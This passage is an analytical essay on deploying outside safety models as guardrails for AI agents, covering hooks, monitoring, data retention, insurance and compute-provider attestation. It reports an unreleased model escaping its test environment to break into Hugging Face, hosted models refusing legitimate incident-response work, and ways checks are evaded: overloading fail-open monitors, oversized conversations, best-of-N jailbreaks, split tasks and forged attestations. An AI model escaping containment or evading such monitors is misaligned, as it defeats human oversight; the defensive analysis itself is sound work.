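The last position is the tool call, where Claude Code lets a deployer insert a script. Anthropic gives the example of a script that blocks a command for deleting whole folders. A script could also send the command to an outside safety model. By default the agent waits for the answer, and Anthropic specifies that a denial overrides an approval if several scripts disagree. A deployer can also let the agent continue without waiting, which works for logging but not for preventing damage.

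Such a script runs on the machine where the agent works, so it could look up facts that the command's text doesn't contain, such as who owns the destination server. Levi argues that a safety model often needs this kind of information, because whether a command is alarming depends on which files and passwords the agent can reach. But anyone who controls the machine can probably edit the script.

The tool-call check in Anthropic's inference hooks is harder to tamper with, but it has less local information. Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration* explains that for some outside services the server receives the service's address and a note on whether Anthropic has confirmed it. That would help the billing firm if the agent tried to send records through an online storage service. For an ordinary command on the firm's own computer, the server gets only the command, so if the command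 is "run backup.py", it may have only the file's name to judge by.

One verdict also covers every tool call in a response. If Claude's response contains five commands and the safety model flags one, Anthropic stops all five.

### When the checker is slow or down

Each check delays the agent, and a long task can need hundreds of them. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands one after another, and the hook checks each command and each result, for a total of about 400 checks. These add 80 seconds to the task if each check takes 0.2 seconds, and about 27 minutes if each takes 4 seconds.

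Anthropic gives the server five seconds by default and ten at most, including the time to connect, and treats a slower answer as no answer. This is too short for human review and limits how long a safety model can reason about a difficult case. LawZero would have to make a guardrail that is as capable as the agent and answers within a few seconds.

Every filter of this kind needs a rule for when no verdict arrives. It "fails open" if it then lets everything through and "fails closed" if it stops everything. Anthropic's hook can be set to do either, and it fails open by default.

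| What happens | Hook set to fail open | Hook set to fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| The server answers too late or not at all | The request goes through unchecked, and Anthropic logs it | Anthropic blocks the request |
| The conversation is too large for the server to accept | The request goes through unchecked | Anthropic blocks the request |
| The server keeps failing, so Anthropic stops calling it | All requests go through unchecked, and the log shows only when this began | Nobody whose requests need a check can use Claude until the hook resets |
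| The request falls outside the chosen percentage, or comes from an exempt employee | The request goes through unchecked | The request goes through unchecked |

After repeated failures, Anthropic waits ten minutes before it starts testing whether the server has recovered. If an administrator has changed any of the hook's settings in the meantime, the automatic tests stop, and somebody has to turn enforcement back on by hand.

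Failing open lets an attacker get past the safety model by overloading it, without having to fool it. The check can also fail without an attacker. According to Anthropic's guide, conversations can reach several megabytes, but nginx, a common web server, rejects anything over one megabyte by default. Levi notes that the longest conversations, with the largest attachments, would then pass unchecked. At the billing firm, those might well be the ones with the most patient records.

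If the hook fails closed, the firm's staff can't use Claude while the safety model is down, which is about 43 minutes a month for a server that works 99.9 percent of the time. It would make sense to fail closed for agents that can reach patient records and fail open for employees who are polishing emails, but the hook has one setting for the whole organization. A firm that has to pick one will be tempted to keep the default.

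### Streamed answers and split tasks

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter has to delay the text or risk letting some of it appear before it is checked. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options. By default, Bedrock's guardrail scans each piece of text before the user receives it. In the faster mode, the text goes out immediately, and the guardrail blocks only what comes after the first piece it flags. For agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* lists a default interval between checks of 50 characters, which is shorter than most sentences. A longer interval lets the filter check more text at once, but the user waits longer for each piece.

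Streaming matters more for dangerous information than for dangerous actions, because a reader may be able to use half of a poison recipe before the rest arrives. A command does nothing until software runs it, so a guardrail on actions, such as the one LawZero plans, can wait for the complete command.

Splitting a task into innocent-looking requests is harder to deal with. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system is meant to find misuse of Claude that is spread over many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that the system had entered public beta. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) says it will support Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as in Anthropic's own products, and will store the monitoring data in infrastructure that the customer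 controls.

That addresses a task split across many requests to Claude, but not one split across models from different developers. A thief could ask Claude for a program that lists files, Gemini for one that compresses them, and an open-weight model for one that uploads them. Each request looks like ordinary programming, and no host receives all three. A gateway would, since it covers more of an operator's requests than any other position, but it is also the easiest position for a hostile operator to avoid, because a thief wouldn't install one. An outside safety model connected to several hosts could put the pieces together if the hosts shared their customers' traffic and could recognize the same customer under different accounts.

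### LawZero's route to adoption

LawZero has not decided where to place its guardrail. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin in July 2026 that there were "multiple pathways". One is the add-on for existing models, with the first products planned for 2027. Saine also imagines working with companies such as Cohere, a Toronto developer of AI models, to build LawZero's method into what they already have. LawZero may later build a new model to compete with ChatGPT and Claude.

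A partnership with Cohere could put the guardrail on Cohere's own servers. There it might cover all of Cohere's hosted customers, and none of them could remove it without Cohere's agreement. It would not cover agents that run on Claude or Gemini.

The inference hook would be a quicker way to place Scientist AI in front of Claude. Scientist AI's decision rule either allows an action or withholds it, which is the kind of answer Anthropic's interface accepts. LawZero's server could also return its estimated probability of harm, but Anthropic would ignore it. The message about a proposed command contains only Claude's latest response, so the server would have to store the earlier conversation and match the message to it. Otherwise, it would assess the command without the employee's request for context. Scientist AI would cover only the Claude Enterprise customers who had chosen to connect it.

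Be Giant describes LawZero's goal as giving control of AI to the people who use and deploy it, instead of the few companies that build it. A hook or a gateway suits that goal well because the deployer decides what to install, but for the same reason it is much less suited to constraining a reckless deployer.

Careful deployers may want the product for commercial reasons. Patriquin reports that large insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, and a company might accept some false positives if a guardrail made the company easier to insure. But a customer that relied on LawZero's verdicts and chose to fail closed would need LawZero's server to be available at all hours, which is a considerable commitment for an organization that had roughly 40 employees in July.

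## Will the companies being monitored accept it?

A company that uses an outside safety model has to let someone else's software read what its staff and agents send to an AI. Anthropic and its business customers disagreed over this kind of access for much of 2026. The analogy to LawZero is imperfect because Anthropic was checking the use of its own model, but customers would have at least as much reason to object to an outsider.

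### Anthropic's retention rule

Many businesses buy AI under zero data retention, a contract term under which the model's host does not store their prompts and outputs. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped allowing this for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period on every platform that offers the models, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

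Anthropic's classifiers already checked each request as it arrived, but some misuse shows up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through. A classifier that keeps no record of earlier requests can't tell that a new variation is part of a series. If each variation independently had a 0.5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 78 percent chance of getting at least one through.

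The other reason for keeping records is that a harmful task can be split across conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Real operations can be much larger. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an Anthropic threat report on an attack against roughly 50 organizations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

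These examples are a good reason to store data for some time, but not for 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic never argued for that number. A patient attacker could also spread the steps over more than 30 days.

### The customers' objections

The rule caused the most trouble on Amazon's Bedrock. Prompts and outputs had stayed inside AWS with every earlier Claude model there. Under the June terms, a company that wanted Fable 5 had to let AWS send its prompts and outputs to Anthropic.

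According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), the data-sharing requirement meant that regulated firms would have to list Anthropic as another company handling their data, amend their data-protection agreements and review the legal basis for each use. Healthcare companies had signed the contract that US law requires for sharing patient records with AWS, but not necessarily with Anthropic. European companies worried that US authorities could demand the stored data. The security researcher Chris Farris also complained that AWS had given security teams no notice before launch.

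Some of InfoQ's evidence comes from anonymous Reddit comments, but large organizations also limited their use of Fable 5. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the data retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because they would have exposed the puzzles.

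AWS has since changed its terms. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now stores the data and carries out any human review itself, and Anthropic receives none of the content. Anthropic still decides which Claude customers on Bedrock may have zero retention, and Bedrock blocks Fable 5 for any customer whose account is set to zero retention without that permission. The developer therefore imposes a safety condition on another company's platform, and the platform's software enforces it. But the condition binds only customers who want the model. A company can choose to do without Fable 5 and set an organization-wide rule that stops its staff from turning retention on.

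In an August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic wrote that its data retention rule would be unpopular and posed real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI announced on August 19 that it would keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to modify its rule, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. OpenAI's announcement can't have been the only reason, because Anthropic developed the replacement with more than 100 customers, which must have taken longer than a day. But customers could switch to OpenAI, and a supplier can hardly impose an unpopular check for long when a rival with comparable models doesn't.

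### Who stores the data and who gets the alerts

OpenAI's replacement for retention is Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer's text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can appeal by sharing the text. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to begin a wider rollout in September.

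Anthropic announced its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1, and it is now in public beta. The customer holds the encryption keys to the stored data, and automated systems analyze a rolling window of it. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or through an API. According to Pogorelec, a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own records. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company, not Anthropic, operates these safeguards.

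| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who runs the analysis | Who receives the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule, direct customers | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| The same rule on Bedrock, current terms | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, direct customers | The customer | Anthropic | The customer |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Bedrock or Google Cloud | The customer | The cloud company | The customer |
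| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | OpenAI | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity |

The new arrangements are optional and restricted to eligible customers. AWS gives eligible Bedrock customers zero retention for Fable 5 until December 31, 2026, after which it will store all their traffic for up to 30 days. AWS also keeps classifier-flagged traffic from most OpenAI models on Bedrock for up to 30 days, although eligible customers can ask for an exemption.

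Neither system keeps the text private from the AI company's software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a program has to decrypt a conversation to scan it, wherever the conversation is stored. It also notes that, as of early September, neither company had published an independent audit or its criteria for calling something unsafe. A customer therefore has to trust that the monitor looks only for what the company says it looks for.

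### An alert in the customer's hands

Monitoring across requests continued after the dispute, but under Anthropic's new system the customer now decides what to do with an alert. Anthropic explains that many regulated firms did not object to human review of flagged conversations but wanted their own employees to do it, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

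OpenAI kept more of its authority than Anthropic did. It can suspend an account based on a category and a severity score, although with so little information it may struggle to tell an attack from an authorized security test. Even under zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy, and its real-time classifiers still refuse requests. But the new system sends the customer the patterns that emerge over days or weeks.

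Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. A customer that takes on this burden needs staff to read the alerts promptly, which may be difficult for a firm much smaller than a bank.

If the customer is the wrongdoer, sending it the alert could be worse than sending none. If a gang of extortionists set up a security consultancy and qualified for the program, an alert would show the gang which of its activities the monitor had noticed, so it could change its methods. The eligibility check reduces this risk, since Anthropic worked mainly with banks and other large companies. A more likely problem is a legitimate firm whose agent breaks into a supplier's database to finish a job faster. The firm's security team gets an alert, but the firm's managers may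 like the result, and nobody outside the firm can make them stop.

The opposite is true if someone steals the billing firm's API key and uses Claude to look for weaknesses in hospital software. An Anthropic reviewer might notice the change in traffic but wouldn't know whether the firm had hired a contractor to do the work. The firm's own staff could find out in minutes and cancel the key. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has found involved stolen credentials, so this is a real advantage. A rogue employee is a similar case, as long as the alert goes to someone else.

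Even with separate storage, an attack that spans several customers may be missed. If a thief used keys stolen from five companies, one for each part of the attack, each company's security team would see only one part.

Regulated firms would accept LawZero's guardrail more readily if they could run a copy of Scientist AI in their own cloud accounts. A guardrail on LawZero's servers would add another company to each firm's list of data handlers, whereas a copy in the firm's account would not need to send any text out. But the firm would have to pay for the hardware to run a very capable model, and a hostile customer could test attacks on its copy until one worked.

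### Refusals and legitimate security work

Blocking interrupts people's work, unlike monitoring after the event. Security analysts often have to take malware apart or explain how an attack works, and their requests can look just like an attacker's. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that safeguards on hosted models slow defenders down while attackers choose models that don't refuse.

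Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for the test. Hugging Face's usual hosted model refused to help investigate the break-in, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. This delayed its response. Most companies could not have made that switch during an emergency. One incident doesn't show how often such refusals happen. Bianco gives no rate, but he advises security teams to measure their own.

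Enterprise Frontier Safeguards does not address this complaint, because Anthropic says it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Customers also treat monitoring and the model's behaviour as separate issues. Pogorelec quotes an engineer at Cisco, Bianco's company, who praises Anthropic's new monitoring.

A refusal does less harm if the security analyst who made the request knows about it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported in June that Anthropic had agreed to tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns. An analyst who doesn't know that a weaker model wrote the answer may rely on it. An outside guardrail should also tell users when it blocks a request, although attackers would then learn which of their attempts had failed.

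AI companies have responded to the larger complaint with programs that relax safeguards for people whose identity they have checked. OpenAI launched one, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, companies can apply for a whole team, and researchers who need even more permissive models can ask for an invitation. Members must still follow OpenAI's usage policies and may not steal data, deploy malware or test systems without authorization.

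Anthropic makes a similar division between models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially for cybersecurity and biology, which allow Anthropic to offer it more widely. The retention rule also applied to Mythos, so its users accepted monitoring along with weaker safeguards. This seems a reasonable exchange, since a company whose model refuses fewer requests needs another way to detect misuse.

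Verified access helps defenders only if they joined before the emergency. It also favours established companies over independent researchers, who may find it harder to prove what they do. An identity check establishes only who opened the account, so a stolen key to a verified account is more useful to an attacker than a key to an ordinary one. LawZero would need its own list of trusted users or a way to recognize the AI companies' lists. Otherwise, its guardrail might block a security team whose work the model's developer had approved.

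### Why a deployer might want a guardrail

A deployer usually bears only part of the harm its agent can cause. Suppose, for illustration, that the billing firm's agent has a 1 percent chance each year of leaking patient records, and that a leak would do $10 million of harm, $2 million of it to the firm and $8 million to the patients. A guardrail that prevents half of all leaks would save $50,000 a year on average, but only $10,000 of that would go to the firm. If the guardrail costs $30,000 a year in fees and time lost to false positives, the firm has a financial reason to refuse it even though society as a whole would benefit. Insurance, liability and purchasing rules have to change that incentive.

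Insurance can make the problem worse. If a policy covered the whole $10 million and cost the same with or without a guardrail, the firm would save nothing by installing one. The insurer would save $50,000 a year on average, so it could offer a discount of $40,000 and both sides would gain. But to set the discount, the insurer needs to know how well the guardrail works, and there is little claims history to learn from. AI is also difficult to insure because a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

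Some insurers have chosen to exclude AI from their coverage instead. Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for US insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion makes a firm pay for its own accidents, which gives a wealthy firm a reason to prevent them. A small firm that a $2 million loss would bankrupt has less reason to care whether an accident causes $2 million or $10 million in damage.

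An insurer could make the guardrail a condition of cover. Insurers already do this with more ordinary precautions against hacking. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a policy on the grounds that the customer, International Control Services, had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The customer agreed to the cancellation. A similar condition for AI would give a deployer a strong reason to keep its guardrail running, but the insurer would probably discover a violation only after a loss.

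Products that combine insurance with safety checks exist for AI agents too. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has agents audited against a standard called AIUC-1 and offers insurance based on the audits. A policy that required another organization's safety model to approve each action would go much further than a periodic audit.

Liability can have a similar effect without an insurer. If courts made the billing firm pay for the patients' losses, the guardrail would save it the full $50,000 a year, and the firm would buy it. Courts can hold a company negligent for omitting a precaution that no statute requires. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios for weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time. A court might reason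 the same way about guardrails, but it would first need evidence that they work and are affordable.

Liability also gives firms a reason to avoid creating evidence. A deployer that ignores an alert and then causes an accident will look worse in court than one that never received an alert. Anthropic's new system leaves the customer to handle alerts, so a security team that does nothing about one may have to explain why. This should make customers take alerts more seriously once they have the system, but it could also deter some from installing a guardrail.

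Large buyers can demand safety checks from their suppliers. In 2025, White House memorandum M-25-21 required US agencies to test high-impact AI before use, monitor it afterwards and stop using systems that don't meet the minimum practices. It allowed waivers and did not require an independent safety model. An agency or a bank could require one in its contracts, and a supplier that wanted the business would have to comply. But buyers can also use this power to limit outside review. Eight members of an association of major financial institutions helped Anthropic define who holds the data and when a person may look at it, and the resulting arrangement excludes Anthropic's own reviewers.

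### Certification in return for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding developers that accept outside oversight. A government would authorize and supervise several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods. A developer could choose to join one, and the body would certify that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused its models, but it would remain responsible under civil rights and consumer protection law.

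Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to steal the billing firm's records. The firm could still sue the criminal if he were found, but it could not recover its losses from the developer. In exchange, the public would get better precautions if the standards were strict enough. Competition between certifiers could weaken those standards, since developers would prefer the cheapest and most lenient certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this.

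Ball thinks such a system should encourage precautions that include monitoring for illicit requests. A certifier could also require developers to run a safety model from another organization, which would let LawZero get its model onto their servers without persuading each deployer. Developers would value the legal protection most if they expected to lose lawsuits over misuse. If courts rarely held them responsible for their customers' crimes, few would accept a costly check to get that protection.

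The legal protection also goes to the developer, while its customers put up with the monitoring and the false positives. A certified developer could lose customers to an uncertified rival, as Anthropic feared with its retention rule, so certification would be worthwhile only if the legal protection was worth more than the lost business. Ball also acknowledges that developers of open-weight models often can't monitor how people use them, so certification would be of little use for an agent running on a downloaded model.

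## Can cloud providers refuse to run a system that lacks a safety check?

Companies that run downloaded models often rent the hardware. If the billing firm moved its agent from Claude to an open-weight model on rented chips, no developer would see the agent's requests, but the compute provider could still stop the agent by switching off the machines. The provider could require customers to run a safety model as a condition of service, but it would have difficulty checking whether they had complied.

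### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, want compute providers to act as intermediaries between governments and AI companies, much as banks do when they check identities and block suspicious payments. They propose four roles:

- As *securers*, providers would help protect a model's weights from thieves and its services from attack.
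- As *record keepers*, they would log who used how much computing power, which would help investigators after an incident.
- As *verifiers*, they would confirm customers' identities and some facts about their systems, such as whether a frontier model has a required license.
- As *enforcers*, they would restrict service to customers who break the rules. They might also disable an AI system that was spreading out of control like a computer worm.

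Under a guardrail requirement, the provider's main job would be to confirm that the safety model was in place and cut off the firm if it was not. The provider would not have to judge the billing agent's commands, because the safety model would do that.

There is some precedent, since compute providers already have legal duties to deal with child sexual abuse material, as Heim and colleagues point out. But providers can find much of that material by comparing stored files with a list of known images. They can't detect a missing safety check this way because there is no file to match.

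### What bills and hardware data show

A provider knows who pays for its chips, how many each customer uses and for how long, and it can measure how busy the chips are. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider can probably use such data to tell a large training run from inference and to estimate how much computing each has used. A training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they exchange data with one another. The billing firm's agent might need only a few chips and do most of its work in office hours.

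More detailed facts, such as what data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test, are out of reach unless the provider can examine the customer's code and data. For the billing firm, the limits would look roughly like this:

| Question | Can bills and hardware data answer it? |
|---|---|
| Who pays for the chips? | Yes, if the customer gave its real identity |
| How much computing has the firm used? | Yes |
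| Is the firm training a model or running one? | Probably |
| Which model is it running? | Not reliably |
| Does a safety model check every command? | No |
| Is the agent copying patient records? | No |

A guardrail would use extra chips, but the provider couldn't tell it from a second agent or find out whether the firm's software acted on the guardrail's output. A customer could also disguise its workload, for instance by adding pointless calculations to make inference look like a scientific simulation. Heim and colleagues list resistance to such evasion as an open research problem.

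### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025, Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military unit. The dispute was over the surveillance of civilians, not a missing safety model, so the case is only an analogy. It still shows how much a large provider can learn about a customer it suspects, and how the customer can respond.

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported that its first review had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. The company said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. It also could not see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

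On August 6, *The Guardian* reported that the military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*, the newspaper found that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, had a segregated area within Azure and captured millions of calls a day. Microsoft opened a new review on August 15 and disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI subscriptions on September 25.

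Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that reviewers had read financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's content. They found evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of *The Guardian*'s account. Smith thanked the newspaper and wrote that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of the company's privacy commitments.

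Microsoft's records could therefore support an existing suspicion, but they had not prompted one. A bill for thousands of terabytes of storage looks the same whether the files are films or intercepted calls. The May review also shows that a deliberate search can miss a violation if nobody has told the reviewers where to look.

Lawfare describes the cutoff as a sign that private companies, as well as governments, can use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance. But the cutoff had little effect on the data. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the unit appeared to have moved the archive, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Military officials quoted in The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked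 from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* said the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost none of it.

The ministry also kept most of its business with Microsoft. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted a spokesperson for the campaign group No Azure for Apartheid, who welcomed the decision but complained that Microsoft had disabled only a small subset of services for one unit.

Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 and left its factual findings unchanged. It promised stronger reviews before signing national security contracts, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* adds that employees will get more ways to raise concerns, including anonymously. Both measures depend on people telling the company what a customer is doing or plans to do. That may work for a large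 military contract that many employees know about, but is much less likely to work when the customer is one of thousands of small ones running an agent.

### Checking for a guardrail without reading the data

Attestation could give the provider better evidence without giving it the customer's data. In attestation, hardware produces a cryptographically signed statement about what software it is running. This is part of confidential computing, a set of processor features that keep a program's memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, customers could use confidential computing to prove detailed facts about their systems without revealing anything sensitive.

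A guardrail check for the billing firm could work as follows:

1. LawZero packages its guardrail with the guardrail's settings and the program that carries the agent's commands to the outside world. It publishes a fingerprint of the package, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The firm loads the package onto a rented machine. The processor computes the fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that the chipmaker built in. The signed statement includes a random number that the provider has just sent, so the firm can't reuse an old statement.
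3. The provider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one.
4. If they match, the provider connects the machine to the network. If they don't, the agent stays cut off. The provider repeats the check at intervals.

The package has to include the software that carries the commands. Otherwise, the firm's own software could carry them and ignore the guardrail's verdicts, while the hardware correctly attested that the guardrail was running. The package also has to include the settings, because a firm that could change Scientist AI's threshold, α, could set it so high that the guardrail blocked nothing. Any update changes the fingerprint, so a provider with an outdated list would cut off every customer that had installed the latest version.

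Attestation also covers only the machine that produces it. The firm could run an approved agent on one server for the provider to see and an unguarded copy on another. To prevent this, the provider could demand attestation from every machine capable of running the agent, but that would include machines that other customers rent for film effects or drug research. Or it could demand attestation only where the hardware data suggest a customer is running a large AI model, but then customers would have a reason to disguise their workloads.

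A guardrail as capable as the agent might need about as much hardware, which could roughly double the firm's bill unless several agents shared one guardrail.

### Is attestation ready?

Much of the technology is on sale. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for AI chips with its H100, announced in 2022. Its Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, extends the protection across a rack of 72 graphics processors, which matters for models too large to run on a few chips.

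These products mainly protect a customer's data from the provider. Using them to prove to the provider that a customer has followed a safety rule is still mostly at the research stage. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) presents a prototype that tests an AI model in a protected environment, so that outsiders can confirm which model was tested and the result without seeing the model's weights. A compulsory guardrail would be harder to build because it has to check commands for as long as the agent runs, while a test ends after a few hours.

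The signatures are not fully secure either. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack named TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD machines. An attacker with such keys could forge attestations, including ones for Nvidia's confidential computing.

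The attack requires physical access to the server, which cloud customers normally don't have, so a provider could still place a fair amount of trust in attestations from its own machines. A company that owns its servers does have physical access, so attestations from those servers are much weaker evidence.

### US rules on chips and cloud customers

If a provider required attested guardrails, its customers could switch to one that didn't, unless a law bound every provider in the country. So far, US rules for compute providers have covered who their customers are and where the chips go, but not whether the software is safe.

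Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the Commerce Department proposed rules in January 2024 that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend record keeping to domestic customers who use computing power on the scale of frontier AI.

The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, removing the basis for reporting training runs. An order Trump had signed in January 2021 still supported the identity checks, but at the start of 2026 US cloud companies did not have the general duty that the proposal would have created.

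Export controls have since become the more important tool. For years they restricted selling advanced chips to China but not renting out the same chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion by BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud.

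A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows the gap. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

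This gives BIS influence over foreign data centers because they need a steady supply of American chips. It also brings back some of the identity checks that the 2024 proposal would have required, since a data center now has to find out who owns its customers. Morrison Foerster advises operators to review how they check ownership.

A government could spread safety models the same way, by granting chip licenses only to data centers that require attested guardrails. None of the changes Morrison Foerster lists does this. The rule could cover a Chinese hospital group with a well-guarded agent if the group used enough computing power, but it would not cover a reckless company in Canada.

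In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which was meant to bring remote access to chips explicitly under export-control law. In June, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Reporting would be voluntary, so companies could still choose not to look for misuse.

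Other proposals concern the location of chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to include a way for the exporter to verify their location. One method times a chip's replies to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that works in a similar way. Such a check could reveal that someone had smuggled a chip to another country, but not whether a guardrail was running on it.

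### One server is enough

Most of these rules apply only to very large amounts of computing. Biden's order, for example, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for training a general-purpose model. A high threshold makes sense for training, which takes thousands of chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer, as its memory requirements show.

Take a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and store each parameter in 4 bits. Since a byte has 8 bits, the model needs

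10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10^11 bytes, or 500 GB.

A common type of server has eight chips with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in total. The model fits on one such server, with 140 GB left for the text it is processing. At 16 bits per parameter, a more traditional format, the weights would need 2,000 GB and at least four of these servers. Using fewer bits per parameter makes a model somewhat less accurate, but often not enough to matter to someone who wants to run a capable agent cheaply.

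If the eight chips were H100s, the server could perform at most about 8 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so it would have to run for about 400 years to reach 10^26 operations. A rule with that threshold would never apply to the server, even if the agent running on it broke into hospital computer systems every week.

The November export rule counts hardware rather than training, but its threshold is also far above one server. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so reaching the threshold takes roughly 760 of them, or 95 servers. The rule adds together data centers networked to work as one, but a customer who rented 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies would apparently stay below the limit at each.

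Lowering the threshold to a single server would cover many universities, hospitals and small firms, most of them harmless. It would be better to require a guardrail for anyone running a model above a certain level of capability, however few chips they rented. But the provider would then need to know which model each customer was running. It can't reliably learn that from hardware data, so this approach would depend on attestation too.

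Models this small are also easy to move. Over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, the 500 GB model would transfer in 40 seconds, while Unit 8200's 8,000 terabytes would take about a week. A customer given even an hour's notice of a cutoff could have the agent running somewhere else before the hour was up.

### Operators that no provider can refuse

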